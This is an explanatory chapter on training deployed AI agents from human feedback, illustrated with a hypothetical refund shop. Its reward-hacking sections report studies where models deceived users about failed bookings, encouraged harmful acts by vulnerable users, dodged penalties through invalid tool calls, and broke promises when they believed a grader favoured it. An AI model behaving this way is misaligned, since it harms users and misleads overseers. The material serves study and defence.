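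DAgger works because the agent trains on the situations its own behaviour leads to. If its error rate in those situations is ε, the expected extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if an expert handles everything after it. If an expert could correct any mistake immediately, u is 1 and the bound for the 15-step conversation falls to 0.3. If nobody can undo a wrong action, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than for plain imitation. The shop can therefore expect DAgger to help more when the agent asks for the wrong document than when it has already sent a payment.

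Auditors should therefore correct the agent's conversations message by message, which is more useful than supplying further transcripts of their own. By the same reasoning, data from a system like Airbnb's, in which an employee chooses what to send, may contain little about recovering from mistakes, because the employee stops most conversations from going far wrong. If a company later removed the employee, its agent could be unprepared for its own mistakes.

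### Lessons written to memory

An agent can also learn from a correction without any change to its weights. For the lost parcel, the process might run as follows:

1. When the audit is complete, the agent receives the transcript, the verdict and the auditor's correction.
2. It compares the correction with what it did and finds the step where they diverged, which was the refusal.
3. It writes one rule to memory: "WHEN a customer reports a missing parcel that the courier lists as delivered, THEN look up the tracking number before deciding." It stores the rule with a question that a future search is likely to match.
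4. When another customer reports a missing parcel, the agent searches its memory, finds the rule and checks that it fits the case.

With only the thumbs-down, the agent could record that refusing immediately had failed, but it would have no evidence about what to do instead.

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested a procedure of this kind on 97 banking tasks from τ-bench. In this benchmark, a language model plays the customer, and a program checks whether the agent left the bank's database in the correct state. Every agent could search about 700 policy documents and attempted each task four times. In the first condition, the agent used no memory. In the second, it learned from being told only whether each attempt was right or wrong. In the third, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure.

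The open-weight model Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4 per cent of attempts without memory, 10.3 per cent with verdicts and 17.0 per cent with corrections. Of the 84 tasks it never solved without memory, it solved 5 at least once with verdicts and 22 with corrections. Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 24.8 to 39.7 per cent with corrections.

Mistral Large learned more from corrections than from verdicts, but it retained the lessons less reliably. After solving a task, it solved the same task on the next attempt 88 per cent of the time when learning from verdicts and 65 per cent when learning from corrections. The tasks it could solve only with corrections were probably harder, which may account for some of the gap. Another possible cause is that the agent applies a general rule to a case that only looks similar.

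These conditions favour memory. The agent met the same tasks repeatedly, success often depended on a rule it did not know, and the feedback was always right. Tablan and colleagues also work for the company that makes the memory system. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), however, concludes that current agents cannot reliably improve from experience over long deployments. It adds that many benchmarks test whether an agent can recall its history, which is easier than using that history to act better.

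### Asking before acting

An agent can learn from corrections after a mistake, but it can also prevent some mistakes by asking a question first. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) combines the two in a method called PAHF. The agent keeps notes on each user's preferences. If a request is ambiguous and the notes don't resolve it, the agent asks the user before acting. If the user then objects to what the agent did, a language model merges the correction into the most similar note or adds a new one.

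Researchers tested PAHF on 40 simulated users in household tasks, such as fetching a favourite drink, and 20 in online shopping. The agents first learned the users' preferences, then took a test without feedback. The researchers then changed the preferences, let the agents learn again and gave them a second test. The table shows the percentage of tasks the agents got right.

| Agent | Household, original preferences | Household, changed preferences | Shopping, original preferences | Shopping, changed preferences |
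|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Both (PAHF) | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

After the household preferences changed, the agent that could only ask questions did worse than the agent with no memory. It stopped asking because its outdated notes left nothing that seemed ambiguous. The refund agent could make the same error if management extends the return period and its notes still contain the old limit.

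Liang and colleagues also prove that the two kinds of feedback address different errors. Suppose a user's preferences change K times over T tasks. Without corrections, an agent's mistakes can grow in proportion to T, whereas an agent that updates its notes after each first mistake makes about K in total. Questions help with tasks that are ambiguous from the start. If each question has m equally informative answers, asking k of them divides the expected mistakes on those tasks by about mᵏ. For 200 ambiguous claims, two questions with three possible answers each would leave roughly 22 mistakes.

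The proof assumes that people answer accurately and correct the agent promptly, which busy customers may not do. In the tests, adding questions to corrections raised the scores by only 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points. Questions helped most early on, when the agents had few notes and would otherwise have had to guess.

### One attempt at each task

In a laboratory, an agent can attempt the same task many times and compare the results, but a customer usually gives it one attempt and, at best, one piece of feedback. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, built a test with this restriction, using 1,800 AI research tasks and 2,000 office tasks. After each attempt, a simulated user gives a score and a comment. This feedback may not reveal a better approach that the agent never tried.

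Self-Rewarded Exploration lets the agent practise a task after the user has moved on. It restores a copy of the files as they were before the task, and the agent makes seven more attempts. A frozen copy of the original model turns the user's feedback into a list of criteria and scores the new attempts against it. Training then makes the attempts with above-average scores more likely. According to the researchers' analysis, the extra attempts improve the best candidate when the gain from finding better approaches is more than twice the largest scoring error, not counting errors that affect all attempts equally.

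The main experiments used a small model, Gemma4-E4B-IT. Over the whole run, the method scored 10.7 points higher than a frozen agent on the research tasks and 4.5 points higher on the office tasks. Policy-gradient training on the single live attempts gained 5.6 points on research but lost 0.4 on office work. A method that stored successful cases in memory gained 2.5 points on research and 0.9 on office work, and one that wrote reusable skills did worse than the frozen agent on both. The refund shop could adopt only part of this approach, because it can restore its order database but would have to simulate the customer.

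*Sleep-Time Training* (Liu, He et al., 2026) trains an agent at night on the previous day's tasks. First, a separate model, GPT-5.6-Luna, rewrites the agent's attempts into corrected demonstrations and runs them, and the agent trains on those that work. In a second stage, the separate model finds the earliest faulty step in a new attempt, replaces only that step and lets the agent continue. The agent then trains on the contrast between the original attempt and the repaired one. As with DAgger, the agent gets corrections in situations it reached by itself.

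After three nights of training, an agent with 4 billion weights scored 40.8 out of 100, compared with 21.8 for the best rival method and about 21 for two methods that used memory. With only one of the two training stages, it scored about 24. It still scored 39.3 when the request gave no hint of the user's preferences, so it had apparently learned them. Each night's training took about an hour and a half on eight graphics processors. But the test covered only four days, with one invented user and simulated services. GPT-5.6-Luna supplied all the corrections and scores, so the results are better evidence for overnight training than for learning from people.

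Fallah and colleagues also found an advantage in training the weights. In their test, an attacking model tries to talk an agent with 8 billion weights into breaking its rules. The untrained agent resisted in 27.2 per cent of cases, and giving it earlier examples to read did not help (24.1 per cent). Two training methods that used only a numerical reward raised this to 43.9 and 49.0 per cent. A third method, which also used written feedback, trained the agent to respond as it would if it had already seen that feedback, and reached 75.2 per cent. Detailed feedback is therefore useful for training weights as well as for writing notes.

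These three studies favour weight training, while Tablan and colleagues got large gains from text alone. Model size may explain much of this difference. The three studies used models with roughly 4 to 30 billion weights, and Tan and colleagues found that small models often failed to read stored skills or carry them out. The kind of lesson matters too, since the banking tasks often depended on a single missing rule. These findings support the shop's plan to start with text, provided its agent runs on a large model.

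### When a person takes the controls

A person supervising a robot can correct it mid-task by taking over its controls. Takeover is a safety measure, but it also produces valuable training data, because the recording of the person's actions starts where the robot got into difficulty.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, used human takeovers to train robot arms on tasks such as fitting a timing belt and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. Their system, HIL-SERL, starts with 20 to 30 human demonstrations. While the robot practises, an operator can take over with a SpaceMouse, a hand controller for 3D movement. A classifier labels camera images as success or failure, and the robot receives a reward only when the label is success. Each training step draws half its data from the demonstrations and half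 from practice.

After 1 to 2.5 hours of training, the robots succeeded almost every time on nearly all the tasks. On average, they succeeded about twice as often as robots trained by imitation learning with the same amount of human data, and they worked 1.8 times as fast. They can become faster because the reward lets them keep a faster movement that works, even if no person has demonstrated it.

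*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the robotics company Physical Intelligence trains a larger model to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. People label each attempt as a success or failure, and in some attempts an expert takes over. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. If it predicts 60 and, ten steps later, predicts 40, the robot is ten steps ahead of the first prediction (60 − 10 − 40 = 10), so the ten steps it just took have a positive advantage.

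The engineers then attach a text label to every action in the data, marking its advantage as positive if the advantage exceeds a set threshold and as negative otherwise. They train the robot's model to imitate all the actions, given their labels. When the robot is running, they give the model the positive label, so it produces the kind of action that went better than expected. This lets the model learn from failed attempts without copying them.

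On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. For each new round, the engineers start again from the original pre-trained model and train it on all the data for the task, because they found this helps prevent drift.

Amin and colleagues are cautious about using takeovers as a source of data because stepping in disrupts the task, even experts do it inconsistently, and takeovers cannot easily teach subtle qualities such as speed. Takeovers mainly fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it would not have found, while the rewards improve the rest of its behavior. An employee who takes over a refund conversation can likewise show the agent how to rescue it, but the shop should not assume that every conversation without a takeover went well.

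More recent work tries to learn more from each takeover. *ReF-HIL* (2026) shapes the critic, the network that estimates how good an action is, around actions close to those the human chose. Its experiments cover five real robot-arm tasks, including precision assembly and handling soft objects, and compare the method with HIL-SERL and HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger in which the person decides when to step in.

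### Hostile and careless teachers

These methods generally assume that the people who give feedback want the system to improve. The best-known case in which many did not is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016, intending it to learn from the people who talked to it. Users soon got it to post racist and antisemitic messages. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours and said that a coordinated attack had exploited a weakness the company had overlooked. Tay posted some of the worst messages because users told it to repeat their words, so it is unclear how much of its behaviour was lasting learning.

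Meta planned for trolls when it released the chatbot BlenderBot 3 in August 2022 and asked the public to rate its replies. In related research that year, Da Ju and colleagues at Meta compared two kinds of methods for separating trolls from helpful users. One kind judges each piece of feedback separately, and the other considers everything a user has contributed. The second kind worked best overall, because trolls tend to misbehave repeatedly. A company can apply it by, for example, training a model on other people's labels and checking how often a particular user disagrees with the model.

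The refund shop's customers have a stronger motive than trolls, since they get money if the agent learns to pay too easily. Suppose a group with 20 accounts makes five false claims a week from each and rates every payment as good. The group supplies 100 of the week's 1,000 ratings, or 10 per cent. If the other customers made one claim each, counting each account only once cuts the group's share to about 2 per cent. This protection is weak if fraudsters can easily open more accounts.

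Newer systems also control what feedback can change. In Tablan and colleagues' system, a filter rejects malicious notes, the agent can save lessons only after a conversation ends, and new notes are not allowed to weaken a verified rule. Liang and colleagues keep each user's notes separate, so one user's corrections cannot affect how the agent treats another. In Fallah and colleagues' test, the attacker writes the messages but a separate program decides the reward, so the agent learns from the attacks how to resist them. The refund shop can do the same by letting customers supply the cases and having auditors decide which outcomes were right.

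Tan and colleagues also tested their method with misleading feedback. At the highest rate they tried, 80 per cent, after 20 training steps the agent still did better than the untrained version, partly because the scoring criteria also drew on the task and the files the agent had produced. Feedback that is wrong at a fixed rate is probably easier to withstand than a campaign by people who adapt to the defence.

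Careless experts are harder to filter out, because most systems trust them. Amin and colleagues label every expert correction as positive, which they consider reasonable if experts always provide good corrections. The refund shop's checks on customers would not catch a tired auditor who approves everything. The shop can detect this by having two auditors mark some of the same conversations and by including a few cases whose correct answer it already knows. It can keep an auditor's marks out of the weekly update until they pass these checks.

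## Checking whether the reward teaches the wrong behaviour

Even if the shop keeps out fraudsters and tired auditors, honest feedback can teach the agent the wrong behaviour. Training raises the reward that the shop computes from feedback, so the agent can learn to exploit cases where a higher reward does not reflect better decisions. Raising this proxy reward in ways that do not serve the intended goal is called reward hacking. The refund agent did this when it learned to pay invalid claims because customers who get refunds leave better ratings. It did not need any concept of cheating to learn this, and no customer had lied.

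### Why a useful reward wears out

A proxy reward usually works reasonably well at first. Customers tend to prefer the clearer and more accurate of the replies the launch version already writes, so the first updates make replies clearer and more accurate. As these gains run out, the easiest remaining ways to raise the score often exploit errors in it, such as customers' liking for replies that sound confident.

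Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this pattern in 2022. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used the scores from one large reward model (a network that scores replies) as the true scores. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then optimised a language model using a small model's scores and tracked both models' scores. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, levelled off and then fell.

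One of their methods was to generate n replies and keep the one with the highest score. The true gain then fitted the curve

gain = d(α − βd), where d² = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Here d measures how far the chosen replies have moved from the original policy, α is how useful the reward is at the start, and β is how fast that usefulness declines. If α is 1 and β is 0.4, for example, the gain is 0.54 for the best of 4 replies, 0.62 for the best of 16, 0.51 for the best of 64 and 0.07 for the best of 1,000. For reinforcement learning, the fitted curve was d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls.

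This experiment used a model as its ground truth, so the fitted numbers do not carry over to real customers. But the turning point was not visible in the proxy score, so a shop that monitored only its reward would keep training past it.

### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Researchers at Meta have since seen a similar trade-off with live users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the Meta AI chatbot to earn heart emojis, which users can attach to a reply. Only about 0.1 per cent of messages get one, so the researchers first trained a reward model on a million conversations to predict which replies would. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that users gave. Nobody had trained those versions to earn hearts, so the test showed only that the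 reward model could rank ordinary chatbots, which is easier than scoring one that has learned to exploit it.

The researchers then trained three versions on a mixture of rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts, changing only the weight on hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from users.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
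|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

As the weight on hearts rose, the model lost more helpfulness for each gain in hearts. In the version with the lower weight, hearts rose by 9.7 per cent and the helpfulness score fell by 4 per cent. In the version with the higher weight, hearts rose by about 28 per cent and the helpfulness score fell by about 16 per cent. The safety score also fell in both versions. Han and colleagues nevertheless write that the model stayed helpful and safe while hearts rose by up to 28 per cent.

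That version also said goodbye repeatedly, especially when a user's message was unclear. Users often give a heart as they leave, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. But the goodbyes explain little of the increase, because if an extra 2.1 per cent of messages get hearts at twice the average rate, the total number of hearts rises by only about 2 per cent. Most of the rest probably came from a more cheerful tone, which Han and colleagues found was the most visible change. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. An obvious hack like the goodbyes can therefore be a small part of a broader change that is harder to notice.

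### How a model learned to target vulnerable users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether user ratings could teach more harmful behaviour. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had it talk to language models that played users and rated its replies. After each round of conversations, they trained it on the best- and worst-rated ones using KTO, the method for separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels described earlier. They repeated this with the updated model until the ratings stopped rising.

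| Setting | What raised the ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | Supporting a user's wish to do something harmful, such as taking drugs | Encourage the user, sometimes with practical advice |
| Help with bookings | Not admitting that the booking tool had failed | Claim success, talk the user out of the trip, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
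| Advice about trying something harmful for the first time | Getting the user to try it, since the simulated users then had a good experience | Leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

Before training, the model behaved well in almost every case, apart from some of the advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. The model explored only through random variation in its replies, which was enough for it to find the harmful behaviour. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion weights developed the same problems.

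The booking setting most resembles the refund shop. A customer cannot see whether the payment function worked, so an agent that promises a refund after a failed payment may get a good rating today and a complaint two weeks later, after the shop has already trained on the rating.

In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users vulnerable, with background descriptions implying that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. The other users preferred sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged harmful behaviour only in their conversations. It still did so when the descriptions did not reveal that these users were gullible, because it could identify them by other differences.

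The average rating would not show this. Suppose honest replies please 60 per cent of all users, while flattery pleases 90 per cent of the 2 per cent of users who are vulnerable and 40 per cent of the rest.

| Policy | Vulnerable users pleased | Other users pleased | All users pleased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 60% | 60% | 60.0% |
| Flatters everyone | 90% | 40% | 41.0% |
| Flatters only vulnerable users | 90% | 60% | 60.6% |

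Flattering everyone would be easy to detect, and training would discourage it. Flattering only vulnerable users is harder to detect because it adds only six good ratings per 1,000 conversations, while chance alone typically moves the total by about 15. But training compares replies within similar situations, and flattery raises the success rate by 30 percentage points in conversations with vulnerable users. The reward for flattery is therefore large wherever the model can identify them.

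Standard tests also missed the behaviour. The model trained on a user group in which 2 per cent were vulnerable scored about the same as the original model on public benchmarks for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language. These benchmarks use general prompts, which are unlikely to contain the cues that trigger the harmful replies.

### Why the remedies partly backfired

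The first of two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was to mix examples from safety training into every round. Even when these made up 75 per cent of the data, the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations barely decreased. The model's benchmark scores improved, however, so it looked safer than it was.

They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations with harmful replies from the training data. They tried a general instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that also trained on the removed conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but none of the four methods worked best in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, the filter could recognise most harmful replies, yet the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained. In the booking setting, the model stopped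 falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead steered users away from booking, which earned good ratings and was harder for the filter to detect.

Penalising every hack that a monitor detects can teach a model to hack in ways the monitor misses. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) instead let the model learn from detected hacks, but confine the resulting changes to a separate set of weights, which they delete after training. In their experiments, this also prevented some hacks that the monitor could not detect. They tested the method only on small models with simple monitors, so it is too early for the refund shop to rely on it.

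Williams and colleagues used simulated users designed to reward bad behaviour, and they concede that the advice setting was unrealistic. Their results therefore cannot show how common vulnerable users are, but they do show that a model can learn bad behaviour from a small minority of such users if it can identify them. This is another reason for the shop to use paid auditors. The agent usually has no information about the auditor who will mark a conversation, so it cannot tailor its behaviour to that person, although it can still learn tricks that fool auditors in general.

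### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that led the model to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

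The refund shop could cause a similar problem by adding ratings to its audits. Suppose an audit gives 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one, and the shop adds w for each good rating. As before, 90 per cent of paid customers and 30 per cent of refused ones leave a good rating. On an invalid claim, refusing then earns 1 + 0.3w on average and paying earns 0.9w, so paying earns more only if w exceeds 1.67. But if auditors can mark only one conversation in ten and the others get no audit reward, refusing earns only 0.1 + 0.3w on average, and the threshold falls to 0.17. A weight between 0.17 and 1.67, which is safe with full audits, would then teach the agent to pay invalid claims.

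Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test that tracked it. Despite the testers' doubts, OpenAI released the update because users had responded well.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later called the release "the wrong call" and promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics are good.

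OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment and does not say how much each change contributed, so the ratings may not have been the main cause. The user trial's failure is easier to explain, because the trial relied on thumbs-up ratings, users' preferences and usage patterns, which all tend to favour a model that pleases people. A trial that uses the same kind of evidence as the reward is likely to have the same flaws.

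### How Composer exploited its reward

Because Cursor can update Composer every five hours, a flaw in the reward can affect users the same day. Besides the gains in surviving edits and user satisfaction described earlier, responses became 10.3 per cent faster. But Jackson and colleagues describe two ways in which Composer learned to avoid bad rewards.

The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor's training system originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make one when it was likely to fail at a task, which let it avoid a negative reward. Suppose success earns 1 and failure −1. On a task with a 30 per cent chance of success, trying earns −0.4 on average, while an invalid call earns nothing. The engineers solved this by counting invalid calls as bad examples. If an invalid call also earned −1, trying would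 be the better choice.

The second was the habit of asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Programmers often give ambiguous instructions, so some questions are useful, and penalising all of them would have been a mistake. But the reward never penalised asking too many, so the engineers changed it to stabilise the rate of edits.

Similar habits appear in simulated training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) mentions a model that began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, and one that stopped using any tool except the terminal. The engineers watch for such habits and add rewards to correct them. They also penalise the model for creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished.

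The report also warns that a common training step can magnify tiny flaws in a reward. Many methods compare several attempts at the same task and divide the differences in reward by their standard deviation. If one attempt earns 1 and another 0, their advantages are 1 and −1. If both are correct but one earns 1.00 and the other 0.99 because of its style, their advantages are still 1 and −1, so a trivial difference affects training as much as a wrong answer does. Cursor leaves out this division.

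### Whether real users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, but argue that hacks are harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation simply gets a higher score, whereas real users want to get their work done and will object to the cheating, so each attempted hack in effect produces a bug report.

This argument is convincing for faults that users notice and dislike. Programmers run the code they receive, and many will complain if it fails. The GPT-4o case also gives it some support, because OpenAI recognised the problem within two days of completing the release, partly from user feedback.

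But in the experiment with 2 per cent vulnerable users, nobody would have filed a bug report, because the vulnerable users liked the harmful replies and the others never saw them. In the booking setting, users could not see that the tool had failed. Even Cursor discovered the excessive questions through monitoring. Jackson and colleagues add that a higher reward must mean a better model if the reward truly captures what users want. This is true by definition, but an operator still has to check whether the reward does capture what users want. The refund shop should expect customers to report refusals they dislike, but not payments they did not deserve.

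### When training favours pleasing the grader

Composer could exploit its reward without knowing that it had one, but some models reason explicitly about how a grader, the process that scores their work, will judge them. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, calls this reward-seeking and distinguishes it from reward hacking. In a well-known example of reward hacking, a game-playing program with no concept of reward spun its boat in circles to collect points. A coding model that decides not to cheat only because a grader would probably catch it is reward-seeking without reward hacking. It behaves correctly, but it might cheat if it believed that nobody was checking.

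Ordinary tests cannot distinguish such a model from one that does what its developers intend, because both behave well when they expect good behaviour to be rewarded. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two by changing what a model believes:

1. They generate thousands of fictional memos, articles and other documents. In these, the grader rewards one coding style, such as single quotation marks, while the company's leadership prefers double ones.
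2. They train one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They give both copies the same programming tasks and compare how often each uses single quotation marks. If the copy that believes the grader rewards them uses them more, the model is following the grader.

The documents have to describe a conflict between the grader's preference and someone else's. If they described only the grader's preference, a model whose goal was to help users might treat it as the users' preference too. The researchers also keep the preferences out of the prompt, because a capable model might otherwise recognise the test.

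They applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership and the law. This increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two. The results changed much less when the documents set two authorities other than the grader against each other, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to documents in general.

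Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but then needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

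The late version had broken the promise at nearly the 87 per cent rate before it saw any documents. It became honest when the documents described the grader as rewarding honesty, even though they also described leadership as preferring task completion. Højmark and colleagues found a similar contrast when the model was under pressure to falsify a report. An operator who saw only the 9 per cent rate could easily conclude that the model valued its promises.

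In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce this pattern with versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it. The two training runs differed, so both results may be right. It is therefore more useful to identify the conditions that produce reward-seeking than to judge reinforcement learning in general.

Varied training may be one such condition. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more common during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* proposes a similar hypothesis based on a toy model, in which enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate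 even if it starts out very rare.

If a model makes 1,000 attempts at one kind of task, training can reinforce a trick that works only on that task up to 1,000 times. If the attempts are split evenly among 100 kinds of task, training can reinforce each such trick at most ten times, but it can still reinforce the habit of working out what the grader rewards up to 1,000 times. The refund agent's weekly training covers a single kind of work, so by this reasoning it is more likely to teach narrow tricks than general reward-seeking. But the underlying language model may already have learned reward-seeking from its developer's much more varied training.

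### Checks on a reward before using it

The shop can look for these problems before it trains on a new reward:

1. Write down ways to cheat and calculate what each would earn. The agent might pay everyone, ask for needless photographs, pass every hard case to an employee or promise refunds it has not sent. If any of these earns more than the right action on the same claim, the shop should change the reward.
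2. List the conversations that get no reward, such as those that crash, end early or miss the audit. For each group, ask whether the agent could put a difficult claim there on purpose, as Composer did with broken tool calls.
3. Optimise harder than planned, in a trial. If the shop trains a model to predict auditors' marks, it can generate 1, 4, 16 and 64 replies to each of 200 past claims and keep the reply with the highest predicted mark. Auditors then judge the chosen replies without seeing the predictions. If quality falls between 16 and 64, weekly training should stop well before it moves the agent that far.
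4. Compare the results with evidence that the reward does not use. For instance, the shop can check the agent's promises against the payment records, which would expose the lie that worked in the booking experiment.
5. Break the results down by type of customer and claim, and read the conversations in which the reward rose most. Nobody can list every vulnerable group beforehand, so someone should also read replies that differ sharply from what the launch version would have written.
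6. Run the same claims with and without signs that an auditor will check them. If the decisions differ, the agent is responding to the audit. If they do not, the result is only weak evidence, because a capable model may recognise the test.
7. Give testers the power to delay an update if something seems wrong, even when they cannot measure it. The shop would lose about a week of improvement, which is usually cheaper than undoing a bad release.

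## Allowing for the system's effect on the people it learns from

The checks on a reward don't account for the shop's customers changing their behavior in response to the agent. Once customers learn that complaining twice gets results, as in the earlier example, the next week's training data contain more repeat complaints, which the agent helped to cause. Auditing every decision correctly would not prevent this.

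Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, describe a similar effect in lending. A bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the applicant then defaults, the prediction looks better than it was. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts, and they analyze what happens when a model is repeatedly retrained in such cases.

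### Stable and optimal points

Engineers usually assume that a model's data come from a source that the model does not affect. Performative prediction drops this assumption. Let D(θ) stand for the data that appear once a company deploys a model with weights θ, and ℓ(z; θ) for the model's loss, or error, on an example z. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

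PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θ).

The model with the lowest performative risk is performatively optimal. It is hard to find, because engineers would have to know how people would respond to models that nobody has deployed. In practice, companies usually retrain. They collect data under the current model θₜ and choose the next model to fit those data:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θₜ).

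If retraining returns the model the company already has, that model is performatively stable, which means no other model would do better on the data that result from deploying it. But deploying a different model would change the data, and that model might do better on the new data than the stable model does on the current data.

### A recommender with a perfect score

Suppose a video site fills a share x of its recommendations with sensational items. Users get used to them, and the share they would choose for themselves, called their taste, becomes 0.2 + 0.6x. Each round, engineers measure taste and set x to match it. Their error is the squared difference between x and taste. The site's owners also believe that a stronger taste for sensational items harms users, and they put the harm at 0.1 times taste.

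| Version | Share shown (x) | Taste that results | Error | Error plus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.0144 | 0.0464 |
| After 1 round | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.0052 | 0.0444 |
| After 2 rounds | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.0019 | 0.0454 |
| After 3 rounds | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.0007 | 0.0468 |
| Where it settles | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.0500 |

Retraining settles at 0.50 even if the engineers include the harm in their loss. In each round they work with tastes they have already measured, so the harm is the same whatever x they choose, and only the error affects their choice. To find the best x, they would have to include the users' response in the calculation:

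(x − 0.2 − 0.6x)² + 0.1(0.2 + 0.6x).

The total cost is lowest at x = 0.3125. The first round of retraining happens to land close to that point, and every later round raises the total while the error keeps falling. By the end, the site has a perfect score and a higher total cost than at launch.

The owners could set x to 0.31 by hand, but taste would then be 0.39, so the setting would look like a mistake. The next retraining would raise x to 0.39, and x would start climbing again. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that an optimal model need not be the best fit to the data its own deployment produces.

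An optimal point can also be undesirable if the loss leaves out something important. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. In one version, the chance of heads is 0.6 plus 0.2 times the forecast. The stable forecast is 75 per cent, which matches how often the coin then lands heads. The optimal forecast is 83 per cent, although the coin then lands heads only 77 per cent of the time. This forecast is overconfident, but its average squared error is lower (0.183 instead of 0.188) because it makes the coin more predictable. If the forecast were about a person, minimising performative risk would reward the system for making that person more predictable.

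### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if people's response is weak enough. They measure the response by ε, the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the weights. The condition is

ε < γ/β,

where γ is the least curvature of the loss, so a high γ means that the data point clearly to one best model. β is the fastest rate at which the slope of the loss can change as the weights or the data change. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the recommender example, ε is 0.6 and both γ and β are 2, so the distance shrinks from 0.30 to 0.18, 0.11 and 0.06, and x comes within 0.01 of 0.50 after seven rounds.

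If people respond too strongly to a system's forecasts, retraining may never settle. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' cases, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half, and 1 otherwise. Retraining alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0 forever, although a constant forecast of one half would have the lowest risk. A navigation app might face something like this if drivers avoid every road it predicts will be busy.

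*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) handles such abrupt responses by letting an institution choose at random among several models. For instance, the app could choose randomly between a forecast of one half and one just below it. Both outcomes would occur equally often, and no single forecast would fit the resulting data noticeably better. The method also needs exponentially fewer deployments than earlier methods that could handle abrupt responses.

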